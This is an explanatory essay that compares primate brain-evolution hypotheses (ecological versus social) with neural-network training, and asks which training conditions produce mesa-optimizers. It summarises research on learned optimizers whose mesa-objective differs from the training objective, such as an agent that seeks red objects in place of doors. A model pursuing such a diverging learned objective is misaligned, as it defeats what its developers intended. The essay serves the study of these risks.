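# Ecological and Social Selection Pressures and Their Counterparts in AI Training

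## Two explanations for large brains, and why they are compared with AI training

Primates have large brains for their body size, and biologists have argued for half a century about why. Most of their explanations fall into two groups. The ecological intelligence hypothesis holds that the demands of foraging and habitat drove the evolution of large brains, because an animal that lives on scattered, seasonal food gains from remembering where the food is and when it will be ready. The social brain hypothesis holds that group life drove it, because an animal in a stable group deals every day with companions who compete, form alliances and sometimes deceive. A selection pressure is a feature of an animal's circumstances that lets individuals with a certain trait leave more offspring. Ecological pressures come from the non-social world, and social pressures come from other agents.

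A large brain needs explaining because it uses so much energy. The human brain takes about 20% of the body's resting energy in adults and about 66% at its peak in childhood, according to *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022). The paper also describes the causes of primate brain size as still in dispute.

AI safety researchers ask a related question about neural networks, the trained programs behind most modern AI. Some networks may only hold a large stock of learned responses, while others may carry out internal search (or internal planning), in which the network compares possible actions or futures before it produces an action. Natural selection and AI training both shape a system from outside by favouring whatever performs well, so the history of brains may offer hints about which training methods lead to internal search.

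### The ecological explanation

Before the 1980s, most researchers assumed that animal intelligence served practical ends such as finding food, remembering safe places and noticing danger, according to *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective* (Byrne, 2018). *Primates, brains and ecology* (Clutton-Brock and Harvey, 1980) quantified a version of this idea by comparing primates' relative brain size, meaning brain size after accounting for body size. Within primate families, leaf-eaters had smaller relative brain sizes than fruit-eaters. Relative brain size also varied with the size of the home range, the area over which an animal normally travels. Biologists took both fruit-eating and wide ranging as signs that an animal had to map food in space and time, as *Comparative tests of primate cognition* (Deaner, 2000) describes it.

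In *Distribution Patterns of Tropical Plant Foods as an Evolutionary Stimulus* (1981), the anthropologist Katharine Milton proposed how that demand might work. In a tropical forest, trees of the same species stand far apart and each bears fruit only for a while, but the pattern is predictable. An animal that remembers where the trees are and when their fruit ripens can go straight to them, saving the time and energy of a random search.

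Milton's example was a pair of monkeys on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. Howler monkeys and spider monkeys there are about the same size, live in the same trees and descend from a common ancestor. Howlers rely on young leaves, though they eat plenty of fruit when they can get it. Spider monkeys live mainly on ripe fruit and keep looking for it even when it is scarce. A howler troop covers about 75 acres, according to *Gut Thinking* (Radetsky, 1995), a magazine account of Milton's fieldwork. The spider monkeys covered at least 750 acres and had thousands of fruit trees to keep track of. Spider monkey brains weigh about 107 grams, compared with 50.4 grams for howlers.

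Milton attributed the difference to a harder foraging problem. A comparison of two species cannot establish that, and her own observations are consistent with other explanations. Fruit provides more quick energy than leaves, so the fruit diet may have supplied the energy for a larger brain without being the reason it evolved. Spider monkeys also forage in small, changing parties, and in Scientific American's *Diet and Primate Evolution* Milton suggests that a larger brain would have helped them recognise members of their own group and learn the meaning of one another's food calls. These demands are social, although they arise from the search for food.

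### The social explanation

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey was puzzled that apes reason impressively in laboratory tests but, as far as he could find, never use their full reasoning powers on practical problems in the wild. He had watched gorillas in the Virunga mountains for two months and thought they led the simplest life of any animal in the forest. Chimpanzees use tools, such as probes to fish for termites, but they learn the technique by trial and error or by copying others. He concluded that practical life tests an ape's knowledge far more than its reasoning.

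Humphrey (1976) argued in *The social function of intellect* that dealing with other apes is the real test of an ape's reasoning. He gave the example of Robinson Crusoe, whose life on the island became really difficult only when Man Friday arrived. A companion may respond to each move in several ways, so planning ahead takes the form of a decision tree, much as in chess, with the present situation at the root and a branch for each move under consideration. Humphrey also argued that this difficulty would grow over generations. If cleverer individuals do better socially and leave more offspring, the next generation faces cleverer rivals, and intelligence ratchets upward until its disadvantages, such as the time taken up by social argument, halt the process.

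Humphrey's case depends on foraging being easy. He wrote that the gorillas' food was easy to harvest "provided they knew where to find it", but Milton thought that knowing where to find it was the hard part. Milton's argument is also mostly about memory, whereas Humphrey described something very close to internal search.

In a postscript, Humphrey credited Alison Jolly, who had anticipated much of his argument in a 1966 paper on lemurs. He also predicted that more socially complex species should be more intelligent, an idea that would occupy biologists for decades. He named two apparent exceptions: wolves are highly social but not correspondingly clever, and orang-utans are clever but not very social. There was no agreed measure of social complexity or intelligence at the time.

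Byrne and his colleague Andrew Whiten gave the idea its best-known label, "Machiavellian intelligence", in the title of a book they edited in 1988. The label refers to Machiavelli's advice that a prince be friendly and generous only as long as it benefits him, so it covers alliances, grooming and making up after fights as much as deception. *Tactical deception in primates* (Whiten and Byrne, 1988) describes a young male chacma baboon in South Africa who attacked a juvenile. The juvenile screamed, and several adults came running over the hill. The attacker stood on his hind legs and stared across the valley, as baboons do when they have spotted a predator or a rival troop. The adults stopped and looked too, and never attacked him. Observers with binoculars found no predator or rival troop in the valley.

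Whiten and Byrne collected their cases by asking other primatologists for sightings. They judged the examples of this tactic to be consistent with the animal representing what others are attending to, but not conclusive evidence of it. Byrne has since written that most records of deception can be explained by good social knowledge and fast learning from lucky coincidences alone. A baboon that once happened to look away and escaped a beating could do it again without working out in advance what the adults would do.

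Robin Dunbar gave the social hypothesis its most influential numerical form. In *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992), he reported that the relative volume of a species' neocortex (the folded outer part of the mammalian brain) correlates with the size of its groups but not with the ecological variables he tested. He proposed that the number of neurons in the neocortex limits how many relationships an animal can keep track of at once, and that a group that outgrows this limit becomes unstable and starts to break up. Ecology still matters in his account because the habitat determines how large a group needs to be, and a species can move into a habitat that requires larger groups only if it evolves a larger neocortex.

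### How developers train a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. It turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. At the start of training, the parameters are mostly random and the output is useless.

Developers improve it by gradient descent. They run the network on some examples and compute a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad. They then calculate, for each parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shift all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, with θ for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the size of the step, each update is

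θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where ∇L(θ) is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to every parameter. A training run repeats this step many thousands or millions of times. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand, and nobody chooses the internal method that produces it.

What the network learns depends on where the loss comes from. In reinforcement learning, the network controls an agent that acts in an environment, such as a simulated maze, a video game or a computer with files on it. The agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing, and the updates make actions that led to high reward more likely. Training is divided into episodes, each of which is one run from start to end, such as a match or an attempt at a maze. The particular maze or match is a task instance, and a developer may use the same instance in every episode or a new one each time.

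In a game with two sides, the developer also has to supply an opponent. One solution is self-play, where the agent trains against current or past copies of itself. Its opponents then improve as it does, much as in Humphrey's ratchet.

Language models are first trained differently, to predict the next token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one. The network receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. People wrote most of the text traditionally used for this training, so predicting it well may require some model of how people think. Developers usually follow this stage with further training, including reinforcement learning.

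### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied most of the vocabulary for comparing training with evolution. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective that the system itself represents. Good results alone do not make something an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none.

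Gradient descent is an optimizer by this definition, since it looks for parameters that lower the loss. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "base optimizer" for a process that shapes another system from outside. The system it produces is usually not an optimizer. But sometimes the learned network may itself run a search, for example by predicting the outcomes of several plans and picking the best. Such a network is called a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", chosen as the opposite of "meta"). The term refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

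A mesa-optimizer has its own objective, the mesa-objective, which need not match the objective of the training process. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. During training, an agent that seeks doors is indistinguishable from one that seeks red things. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent that seeks red things would competently navigate to the red objects instead of the doors.

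Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate the same split. Natural selection is a base optimizer that scores organisms by how well they pass on their genes. It produced plants, which follow fixed rules that selection has tuned, and humans, whose brains search for ways to get what they want. Humans often want something other than to pass on their genes, and many choose not to have children. They call this "an evocative analogy" and warn that it will not survive close scrutiny, partly because evolution is more complicated than this sketch.

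Hubinger and colleagues ask when a base optimizer should produce a mesa-optimizer, and they compare tic-tac-toe with survival on the savanna. A short list of rules plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network trained on it does not need to search. Human survival on the savanna, by contrast, seemed to benefit from optimization inside the brain, because no fixed list of responses could have covered so many different situations. They develop this contrast into a small model of where optimization effort is best spent. They also suggest that a system that has to reason about humans, who often act as optimizers, may reuse the same machinery to do its own optimization. Biologists have proposed roughly these two things, diverse surroundings and other minds, as causes of large brains.

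### What the comparison is meant to answer

This comparison raises two questions. The first is which parts of AI training act as ecological pressure and which as social pressure. The obvious candidates are generated environments, opponents that learn, and text written by people, but it is not clear in advance where each belongs. The second is whether statistics on brain size across species can predict which training methods will produce mesa-optimizers. That would require brain size to be a proxy for internal search, and gradient descent to respond to a given pressure roughly as natural selection did. Neither assumption is obviously true. For example, the spider monkeys Milton studied have brains about twice the size of howlers', but the difference might support better memory without any more search.

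The answer would matter to a developer choosing between training methods. If variety in the environment produces internal search, a developer who wants to avoid it could keep each system to a narrow task, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest building many specialised systems instead of one general one. If clever opponents are the main cause, narrowing the task would help less, and self-play would deserve closer monitoring. If modelling people is enough to produce internal search, the pressure is already present in the first stage of training a language model, before developers add games or opponents. Each precaution could also make a system less capable, because variety and strong opponents help make trained systems capable.

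A developer could in principle inspect the finished network instead of predicting what training will produce. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues thought this would be hard, because researchers had limited means of reading a network's internal computation and no precise general definition of an optimizer to check it against. They also called the conditions that lead training to produce mesa-optimizers "very poorly understood". To the extent that inspection remains unreliable, the developer has to judge the risk from the training set-up.

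## What counts as ecological or social pressure in a training run

Treating a maze generator as a habitat, or a copy of the agent as a rival, assumes that the other parts of evolution also have counterparts in training. Natural selection works on a population whose members differ in ways that their offspring inherit. Variants with higher fitness, meaning those that leave more offspring, become more common over the generations. Each animal also learns during its own lifetime and must supply its brain with energy.

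Some researchers treat AI training as evolution, with each episode as a lifetime. Others treat a whole training run as the learning that one individual does between birth and adulthood.

| In animals | Training as evolution | Training as learning within one lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | The network's parameters | The code that sets up the network, its learning rule and its reward |
| Lifetime | One episode | The whole training run |
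| Generation | One update, based on a batch of episodes | One version of the code and the run that tries it out |
| Fitness | High reward or low loss | The developers' judgement of which version to build on |
| Heritable variation | Usually none: one network changes, in the direction of the gradient | Changes that developers make to the code |
| Cost of brain tissue | Compute, within a limit that developers set beforehand | Compute, which developers weigh when they choose the network's size |

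Whether training is more like evolution or like one lifetime affects which evidence about brains is relevant. Comparisons between species are the right kind of evidence if training is like evolution, because they show what a pressure does over many generations. If training is like one lifetime, it would be better to compare animals of the same species raised in different conditions. Howlers and spider monkeys would then correspond to two network designs, and the difference between their brains would reveal little about what either design learns from a given kind of training.

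### Byrnes's case for the lifetime reading

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends the lifetime reading in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that could learn to understand new subjects about as widely as people do. In Byrnes's version of the analogy, evolution corresponds to the engineers, the genome to their code, learning within a lifetime to training, and an adult's thought and action to the trained agent.

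Byrnes argues against a package of three claims. The first is that an automatic outer process, such as gradient descent, will find an inner algorithm. The second is that this outer process will do most of the design, leaving its programmers unable to say how the result works. The third is that the inner algorithm will be intelligent on its own, with the outer process switched off. He finds any two of these plausible together but doubts that all three will hold.

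One of Byrnes's reasons is that each episode would be long. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex has over 100 trillion connections, so people must learn nearly all their knowledge after birth. An outer search that copied this arrangement would have to run each candidate learner from scratch until it understood the world, which he guesses would take at least weeks or months. With so few trials, the search would gather little information, and the programmers would end up studying each result and redesigning the learner by hand.

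The outer process could instead give the inner system its knowledge in advance, as training does for a language model. Byrnes sees a problem with this too, because training would tend to reward prior knowledge. Any task meant to reward learning within an episode is easier for a system that already knows the material.

Byrnes's argument about efficiency bears most directly on internal search. To search a tree of moves, a program has to store positions, try continuations and return to earlier positions. A trained network would have to build all this from the operations its architecture provides, which are mostly matrix multiplications. Byrnes expects the result to run orders of magnitude slower than the same search in ordinary code, so developers who want search would do better to write it themselves. Hubinger and colleagues similarly suggest that building tree search into a system may reduce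 the benefit of the system learning its own.

Commenters on the post disputed each step. Several pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which can read a thousand-word article and answer questions about it. Nobody programmed that ability, so training seems to have produced something that learns. Byrnes accepts this in a limited sense but doubts that such a system could keep extending its knowledge indefinitely without further training. Another commenter argued that reinforcement learning shapes the large-scale organisation of a network much as evolution shaped the regions of the brain. A third commenter expected a slowdown of much less than tenfold for almost any algorithm that people care about. Neither side measured the slowdown, and their guesses lead to very different expectations about learned search.

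Byrnes's conclusion is about how people will build AGI. Even if he is right, a much weaker system could still learn some internal search by gradient descent, and that is enough to make the effect of training conditions worth studying.

### Pope's objection

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Quintin Pope, 2023) criticises the use of the evolutionary reading to predict a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI abilities modelled on the rise of human civilisation within a very short stretch of evolutionary time. Pope attributes the human jump to an unusual feature of evolution. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies, while selection makes one small change to the species' genes. A brain that makes two updates a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of evolution.

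Humans avoided some of this loss when they began to pass on knowledge through culture. Pope estimates that, even if only one part in 10,000 of each generation's learning survived, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. AI developers do not discard billions of learning steps for each update, so he sees no similar untapped gain for AI. As evidence, he cites Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a method with one learning loop inside another, which used 10 to 40 times more compute on the inner loop. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner loop's compute and got about the same performance.

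He also rejects the idea that modern people are a trained system meeting unfamiliar conditions, which writers on AI often illustrate with people who choose not to have children. On his account, each person learns afresh in the world they are born into, so ancient and modern humans are two separate training runs on different data.

Pope uses his estimate of a billion learning steps per generation to dispute a forecast, but it also matters for selection pressures. With that much learning in each generation, evolution acts largely on how animals learn. Gradient descent shapes a network's behaviour directly, so conditions that made animals better learners might only give a network a larger stock of fixed responses. The contrast is somewhat weaker for language models, which learn from the text in front of them and lose what they learned when the text ends, much as an animal's learning ends with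 its life. But even a million-token text offers only about a thousandth as many steps as the lifetime in Pope's estimate.

Natural selection produced brains that search, so the evolutionary reading still provides what Hubinger and colleagues call, with a qualification, an existence proof. This one case does not show how often such a process succeeds, or whether gradient descent would also produce search.

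### How gradient descent differs from natural selection

Natural selection acts on DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel. The genome is far too small to list the strength of every neural connection, so selection favours compact descriptions of the brain. A general search procedure may be one compact way to get good behaviour in many situations. Gradient descent sets each parameter directly, without this funnel, so the same degree of variety might push a network towards search less strongly than it pushed animals. Hubinger and colleagues also describe pressures that could favour search in networks. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions even without explicit training for simplicity, and a network too small to store every answer has to compress.

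Selection can also enlarge a brain over many generations. In ordinary training, the designer fixes the number of parameters at the start, and gradient descent can only change their values. Network size, the counterpart of the brain size that biologists measure, therefore cannot respond to the environment during a training run. The environment can only affect how the network uses its existing capacity. Developers often choose larger networks for harder tasks, but that increase in size comes from their decision rather than from training.

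Limits on computation also act differently in evolution and in training. An animal that could manage with a smaller brain would need less food. A network of fixed size usually performs about the same amount of arithmetic whether or not that arithmetic amounts to search, and the loss seldom penalises it. Compute therefore limits what the network can do without rewarding it for doing less. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on the length of the learned program to encourage mesa-optimizers, and a penalty on running time to discourage them, because it favours answers worked out during training. Developers can add pressure to compute less, for example by penalising a language model for long written reasoning before it answers.

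Selection can act on differences among living variants only after they have survived and reproduced or failed to, whereas gradient descent combines information from many episodes into one calculated step. Both are local processes that improve what already exists through small changes. A search procedure may be useless until most of its parts are in place, so either process could fail to produce one even in conditions where the complete procedure would be useful.

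### Four tests for a source of difficulty

Habitats and rivals combine several properties that training can supply separately. Variation between episodes stops a learner from succeeding with one memorised solution. If the source of difficulty also reacts to the learner, good play depends on anticipating its responses, as in Humphrey's decision tree. If the source adapts over the course of training, a successful strategy can stop working, which drives Humphrey's ratchet. And if the source has goals, a learner may be able to predict its behaviour in new situations by working out those goals.

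Milton's fruit trees vary with place and season, but they barely react to a particular monkey and do not pursue goals. A rival baboon also varies with place and time, but it reacts to the individual it faces and pursues goals of its own. The sources of difficulty in AI training fall between these two cases.

| Source of difficulty | Varies between episodes? | Reacts to the learner? | Adapts to the learner over training? | Has goals of its own? |
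|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated levels | Yes | Only as objects do, such as a block that moves when pushed | Only if the generator tracks the learner's progress | No |
| Fixed scripted opponent | Little, unless the developer randomises it | Yes | No | No, though its author had one in mind |
| Self-play | Yes, as the copies change | Yes | Yes | In part: each copy has its own reward |
| Population of learning agents | Yes, among opponents as well as over time | Yes | Yes | In part, and rewards may differ between agents |
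| Human-written text | Yes | No | No, in ordinary next-token training | The writers did; the text does not |

A scripted opponent is more like a predator with fixed habits than a companion. The agent has to take its reactions into account, but once the agent finds a winning method, that method keeps working. A generator that raises the difficulty as the agent improves does adapt, but it doesn't play against the agent within an episode. It therefore produces something like the rising difficulty Humphrey described, but in a world with no other minds.

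The last column needs care when the opponents learn. Self-play guarantees opposed interests, but a network rewarded for winning does not necessarily represent winning as a goal or plan how to win.

Human-written text fits neither group. Its content is heavily social, with arguments, negotiations and lies, and a network can learn a great deal from it about how people respond to one another. But no one responds to the network during next-token training. The text is already written, so the network's guess has no effect on what follows.

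### Human behavioural ecology and reinforcement learning

*Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior* (Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2020) connected the two fields more broadly. It started from human behavioural ecology, which studies human behaviour as a set of adaptive responses to the environment. In its scheme, a variable climate changes the supply of food and the danger from predators. Those changes affect how well individuals adapt and how strongly groups cooperate or compete. Individual adaptation and group dynamics both lead to tools, language and culture, which in turn alter the environment.

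They match adaptability to meta-reinforcement learning, in which an outer loop adjusts a learner to do well across many environments, while an inner loop learns within one of them. The outer loop resembles evolution and the inner loop resembles individual development, so both readings of training apply, one to each loop. Group dynamics correspond to reinforcement learning with several agents, including autocurricula, where improvements by some learners create new challenges for others. Culture corresponds to experiments in which agents develop communication or social conventions.

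The speed of change is the most useful detail in this mapping. Natural selection may favour innate behaviour in a constant environment, while a variable environment may favour animals that switch between innate behaviours in response to cues. Learning is the likely result when conditions change noticeably between generations but slowly enough within one for past experience to remain useful. Checking only whether an environment varies between episodes is therefore too coarse a test, since a learner might need just a set of responses and a way to choose among them. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier suggest that experimenters treat the rate of change as an adjustable setting.

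The paper also criticises the choice of games in multi-agent research. Most work on cooperation has used situations that call for altruism or tempt each agent to exploit the others. By one account of human origins, cooperation began in situations like a stag hunt, where hunters catch large prey only if they work together and each gains by joining in. Agents in such a game have to coordinate but have little reason to deceive each other, so "social pressure" can place quite different demands on agents, depending on the game. The paper offers hypotheses and parallels but reports no experiment that tests them.

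### Is "social versus ecological" a false contrast?

Nisioti and Moulin-Frier treat group life as a result of the environment. Dunbar and Shultz go further in *Four errors and a fallacy* (2023), where they argue that group living is a means to an ecological end, such as finding food, avoiding predators or holding off rivals. In their view, the real contrast is between solving such a problem individually and solving it as a group. Solving it as a group adds the step Dunbar described in 1992, in which a species needs a larger neocortex to hold a larger group together.

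This changes how to compare diet and group size as explanations of brain size. Suppose that predators favour larger groups, and larger groups favour larger brains. Larger brains need more energy, so diet has to improve. Diet would then be related to brain size without being the original pressure. It could also be a cause, or a later benefit that arose when large-brained animals began using their brains to forage. Dunbar and Shultz add that food is not always what limits an animal. Chimpanzees could feed themselves in the forests south of the Congo River but do not live there, apparently because both lions and leopards do. Chimpanzees seem able to cope with either predator, but not with both.

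The argument is partly a defence of Dunbar's own position, and the paper also criticises rival studies' statistics, but the causal point holds regardless. It explains why animals live in groups but not what problems they face there. A baboon that joined a troop for safety still has to predict other baboons, and the hardest to predict may be those competing for rank or mates within the troop.

The four tests therefore survive the objection, since they describe the problem the learner faces, whatever caused it. "Ecological" and "social" work less well as names for rival causes, and how much they mislead depends on the training set-up. In chess self-play, there is no food or predator outside the game, and the developer supplies the opponent. The opponent is therefore the whole problem, which is not the case in any animal society. When several agents forage in a shared world, by contrast, they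 may learn to cooperate because cooperation gets them more food. The chain that Dunbar and Shultz describe could then operate inside the training run, and there might be no single answer to whether the habitat or the other agents produced a skill.

Dunbar and Shultz include cultural transmission among the ways a group can solve ecological problems, and much human writing, from recipes to proofs, passes on solutions of this kind. A language model receives these solutions without having faced the original problems or lived in the group. That could reduce the need for internal search, because the answer is often already in the training data. Where the text records people weighing options, predicting it could also teach the model to do the same.

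## Why varied environments favour search over fixed responses

Hubinger and colleagues turned their contrast between tic-tac-toe and the savanna into a short formula for dividing a limited amount of training between two uses. The base optimizer can tune the network's responses directly, or it can build a network that works out its own responses when it meets a situation. The best division depends on how varied the situations are.

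### The optimization budget

The unit is one bit of optimization power, which is enough to halve a set of candidates. Picking one policy (a rule for choosing actions) out of 1,024 takes ten bits, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesise that any given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits. The base optimizer can supply them during training, or the network can supply them while it runs. The formula has four quantities:

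- P is the number of bits the base optimizer applies over the whole training run. It grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.
- N is the number of task instances in the environment, on the assumption that each needs a completely different policy.
- x is the number of bits the network applies through its own search in each instance.
- f(x) is the number of bits the base optimizer must spend to get a network capable of x bits of search.

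After paying f(x), the base optimizer has P − f(x) bits left for tuning. It has to spread these over all N instances, and tuning for one instance does nothing for another, so each receives (P − f(x))/N. The network's own search needs no such division. It runs afresh each time, and all x bits go to the instance at hand. The total for each instance is therefore

(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that training arrives at the x that makes this total largest. The base optimizer cannot overspend, so P − f(x) must be at least zero. One more bit of search adds 1 to the total, and paying for it takes away 1/N of whatever it cost to build. Search should therefore grow until the next bit would cost N bits, or until the budget runs out.

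Suppose first that every bit of search uses the same amount of the budget, k, so that f(x) = kx. The total becomes P/N + x(1 − k/N). If N is smaller than k, the bracket is negative and any search lowers the total. If N is larger than k, every bit of search raises the total, so the best choice is to use the whole budget for search. With P = 10,000 and k = 100, the whole budget produces 100 bits of search. Tuning alone gives each instance 200 bits in an environment with 50 instances, which is better than search, but only 10 bits in an environment with 1,000, which is worse.

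Each extra bit may well require more resources than the one before. If f(x) = x², the best x is N/2, up to the 100 bits that a budget of 10,000 allows.

| N | Bits per instance from tuning alone | Best x | Bits per instance at the best x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 125 |
| 200 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

With 10 instances, search adds a quarter of one per cent, which might not be enough to influence a real training run. With 1,000 instances, the rule x = N/2 gives 500 bits of search, which would use 250,000 bits of training. That is more than P allows, so x stops at 100, and each instance gets ten times what tuning alone could give it. Longer training does not always lead to more search in this model. Doubling P when N is 10 leaves the best x at 5, and all the extra bits go into tuning. Doubling it when N is 1,000 raises x from 100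 to about 141, unless the computing power available to the network when it runs keeps x lower.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Their best real examples are chess, Go and shogi, where the strongest programs in 2019 combined learned heuristics with hand-written tree search. They thought that a network trained to play chess well without hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like tree search itself, given realistic limits on computation. These programs are evidence that search is useful when most positions are new, but not that training would have found it, since the designers supplied it.

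### Which assumptions matter most

N has the largest effect on the result and is also the hardest quantity to measure, because instances rarely need completely different policies. If following the left-hand wall leads to the exit in 1,000 different mazes, one policy solves them all and N is 1. If the mazes fall into ten families, each with its own rule, N is about 10. In the table, that is the difference between 100 bits of search and 5. Hubinger and colleagues admit that N is vague, since an environment might keep its broad layout and randomise the details, or contain two quite different kinds of instance. They suggest holding N constant at every level of detail but one and asking what happens as diversity changes at that level.

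The formula also assumes that f does not depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same in any environment, so the resources needed to build it should be roughly constant. That seems reasonable for the step that compares options, but a search also needs information about which actions are available, what each would lead to and which results are good. In chess, the same rules apply in every position, so one model of the game is enough. If the rules changed from instance to instance, the network would need many such models or a way to learn the rules on the spot, and f would rise with N.

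How much this matters depends on how fast f rises. In the linear case, if k were 2N, search would never be better than fixed responses, however varied the environment. If k were 10√N, search would be better once N passed 100. Variety should therefore favour search most strongly when situations differ but actions still have the same kinds of consequences.

Finally, training may not reach the best x even when the formula is right. Hubinger and colleagues call a learned algorithm reachable if training can get to it through a series of small changes, nearly all of which improve performance. Suppose that the first bit of search requires 5,000 bits of groundwork, and that each bit then costs 100. With P = 10,000 and N = 1,000, a finished search procedure would give each instance 50 bits, instead of the 10 it would get from tuning alone. But after putting 4,000 bits into the groundwork, a training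 run would have no search yet and only 6 bits of tuning per instance. A process that follows immediate improvement would abandon the groundwork long before it was complete.

### Short programs and fast programs

Hubinger and colleagues describe another pressure towards search, one that does not require a varied environment. A network trained on one long, complicated maze could memorise every turn, but that list would be a long program, whereas a general method for finding a path through any maze is fairly short. If training favours short programs strongly enough, it might produce the general method, and the network could then solve mazes it had never seen. The researchers expect the effect to be greatest where the details vary widely but one high-level strategy covers them, as in chess. A classifier trained on random noise would not show this effect, because noise has no pattern to compress.

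This weakens the case for narrow tasks as a precaution, though perhaps only slightly. The route through a maze with 1,000 left-or-right choices takes only 1,000 bits to store, and a network with millions of parameters has plenty of room for that. The pressure towards search would have to come from a strong preference for simplicity.

A penalty on running time should discourage search. Hubinger and colleagues speculate that, among Boolean circuits (fixed arrangements of logic gates), neither the smallest circuit that solves a problem nor the one with the fewest layers can be a mesa-optimizer. Memory relaxes the limit on time. A simple network has to finish its computation within a fixed number of layers, but a recurrent network passes part of its internal state from one step to the next, so it can store intermediate results and continue. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect networks with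 memory to be more likely to learn search.

### When learning pays for an animal

Biologists have a similar theory about learning. *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) summarises a condition that David Stephens reached in 1991, in which events change between generations but are regular within one. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier use essentially the same condition.

If an animal chooses between red and blue berries and the red ones are always good, its genes can encode the preference, and time spent learning is wasted. If the good colour changes every day, learning doesn't help either, because yesterday's good colour doesn't predict today's. Learning helps when the good colour differs between parents and offspring but stays the same for most of one life. *A case for environmental statistics of early-life effects* predicts that animals whose surroundings stay stable for life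 should learn early and then mostly stop, because further sampling gives them little new information. It also predicts that animals whose conditions shift within a lifetime should give recent experience more weight and be able to overwrite what they learned earlier.

Stephens and his student Aimee Dunlap tested the theory through selection experiments on fruit flies. In her dissertation, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), she varied how fixed the best action was and how reliable experience was over 30 generations. In the simplest case, a fly with an inborn preference is right as often as the best action stays the same, and a fly that learns is right as often as its experience is reliable. If the best action is the same in 60% of generations and experience is right 90% of the time, the learner does better. If the best action is instead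 the same in 95% of generations, the fly with the inborn preference does better. She found that the two factors together determined when learning evolved.

Her second experiment varied the reliability of smells and colours separately for 40 generations. The fly populations became better at learning about whichever cues were reliable. *Experimental evolution of prepared learning* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2014) pairs a mathematical model of this effect with selected fly lines. Variety can therefore favour learning about particular useful cues without producing a general ability to learn.

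These experiments are stronger evidence than comparisons between species, because the experimenter controls how the environment changes, while a comparison has to assume what past environments were like. But *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019) describes the literature of direct tests as still small and notes that models differ markedly in how they define change. *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference* (Mery and Kawecki, 2004) points out that inborn and learned behaviour can also influence each other's evolution. *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, a review of fruit-fly research, reports evidence that learning can speed up genetic change in some circumstances and slow it in others.

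Simulations can vary the conditions more finely. Kozielska and Weissing (2024), in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, evolved populations of 1,000 simulated foragers. Each had a ten-node network that predicted the quality of food from a cue such as its colour. Foragers could spend part of their 500-step lives learning, which left less time to feed. When the link between cue and quality changed slightly every 100 generations, foragers that could not learn chose food about as well as those that could, and they gathered more energy because they spent no time learning. When the link changed greatly every generation, foragers that could not learn chose food no better than chance.

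Once learning evolved, the time spent on it hardly depended on how often or how far the environment changed. This is closer to the linear budget's all-or-nothing result than to the quadratic budget's gradual increase. At the start, learning gave the random networks no benefit, so the learning period could shrink to nothing before the networks became good enough to use it. To prevent this, Kozielska and Weissing had to fix the period at 20 steps for the first 10,000 generations.

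Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, found a similar obstacle with gradient descent. Their agents chose repeatedly between two options, one of which always paid zero. The other's average payoff stayed constant within an episode but varied between episodes around −1. When the standard deviation of that average was 0.5, the uncertain option was better in only about 2% of episodes, so an agent might as well ignore it. At a standard deviation of 2, it was better in about 31%, and trying it could be worthwhile. Even then, a fixed choice was best if individual payoffs were too noisy or the episode too short for the agent to learn enough in time to profit.

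The trained networks broadly followed this theory, with a sharp boundary between learning and not learning. Lange and Sprekeler then trained 1,000 networks from different starting points on a task just inside the region where learning was optimal. Some explored and learned, while others never tried the uncertain option. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 adopted similar strategies. The same training conditions can produce different kinds of network by chance, at least where the advantage of learning is small.

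### Variability selection

In the 1990s, the palaeoanthropologist Richard Potts proposed the variability selection hypothesis, which holds that repeated swings in climate and habitat favoured hominins (humans and their extinct close relatives) who could cope with many conditions over those specialised for one. Older accounts, such as the savannah hypothesis, instead tied traits like walking on two legs to a single change in habitat. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier give the example of dry periods, when generalist species could still find food but specialists lost their niche.

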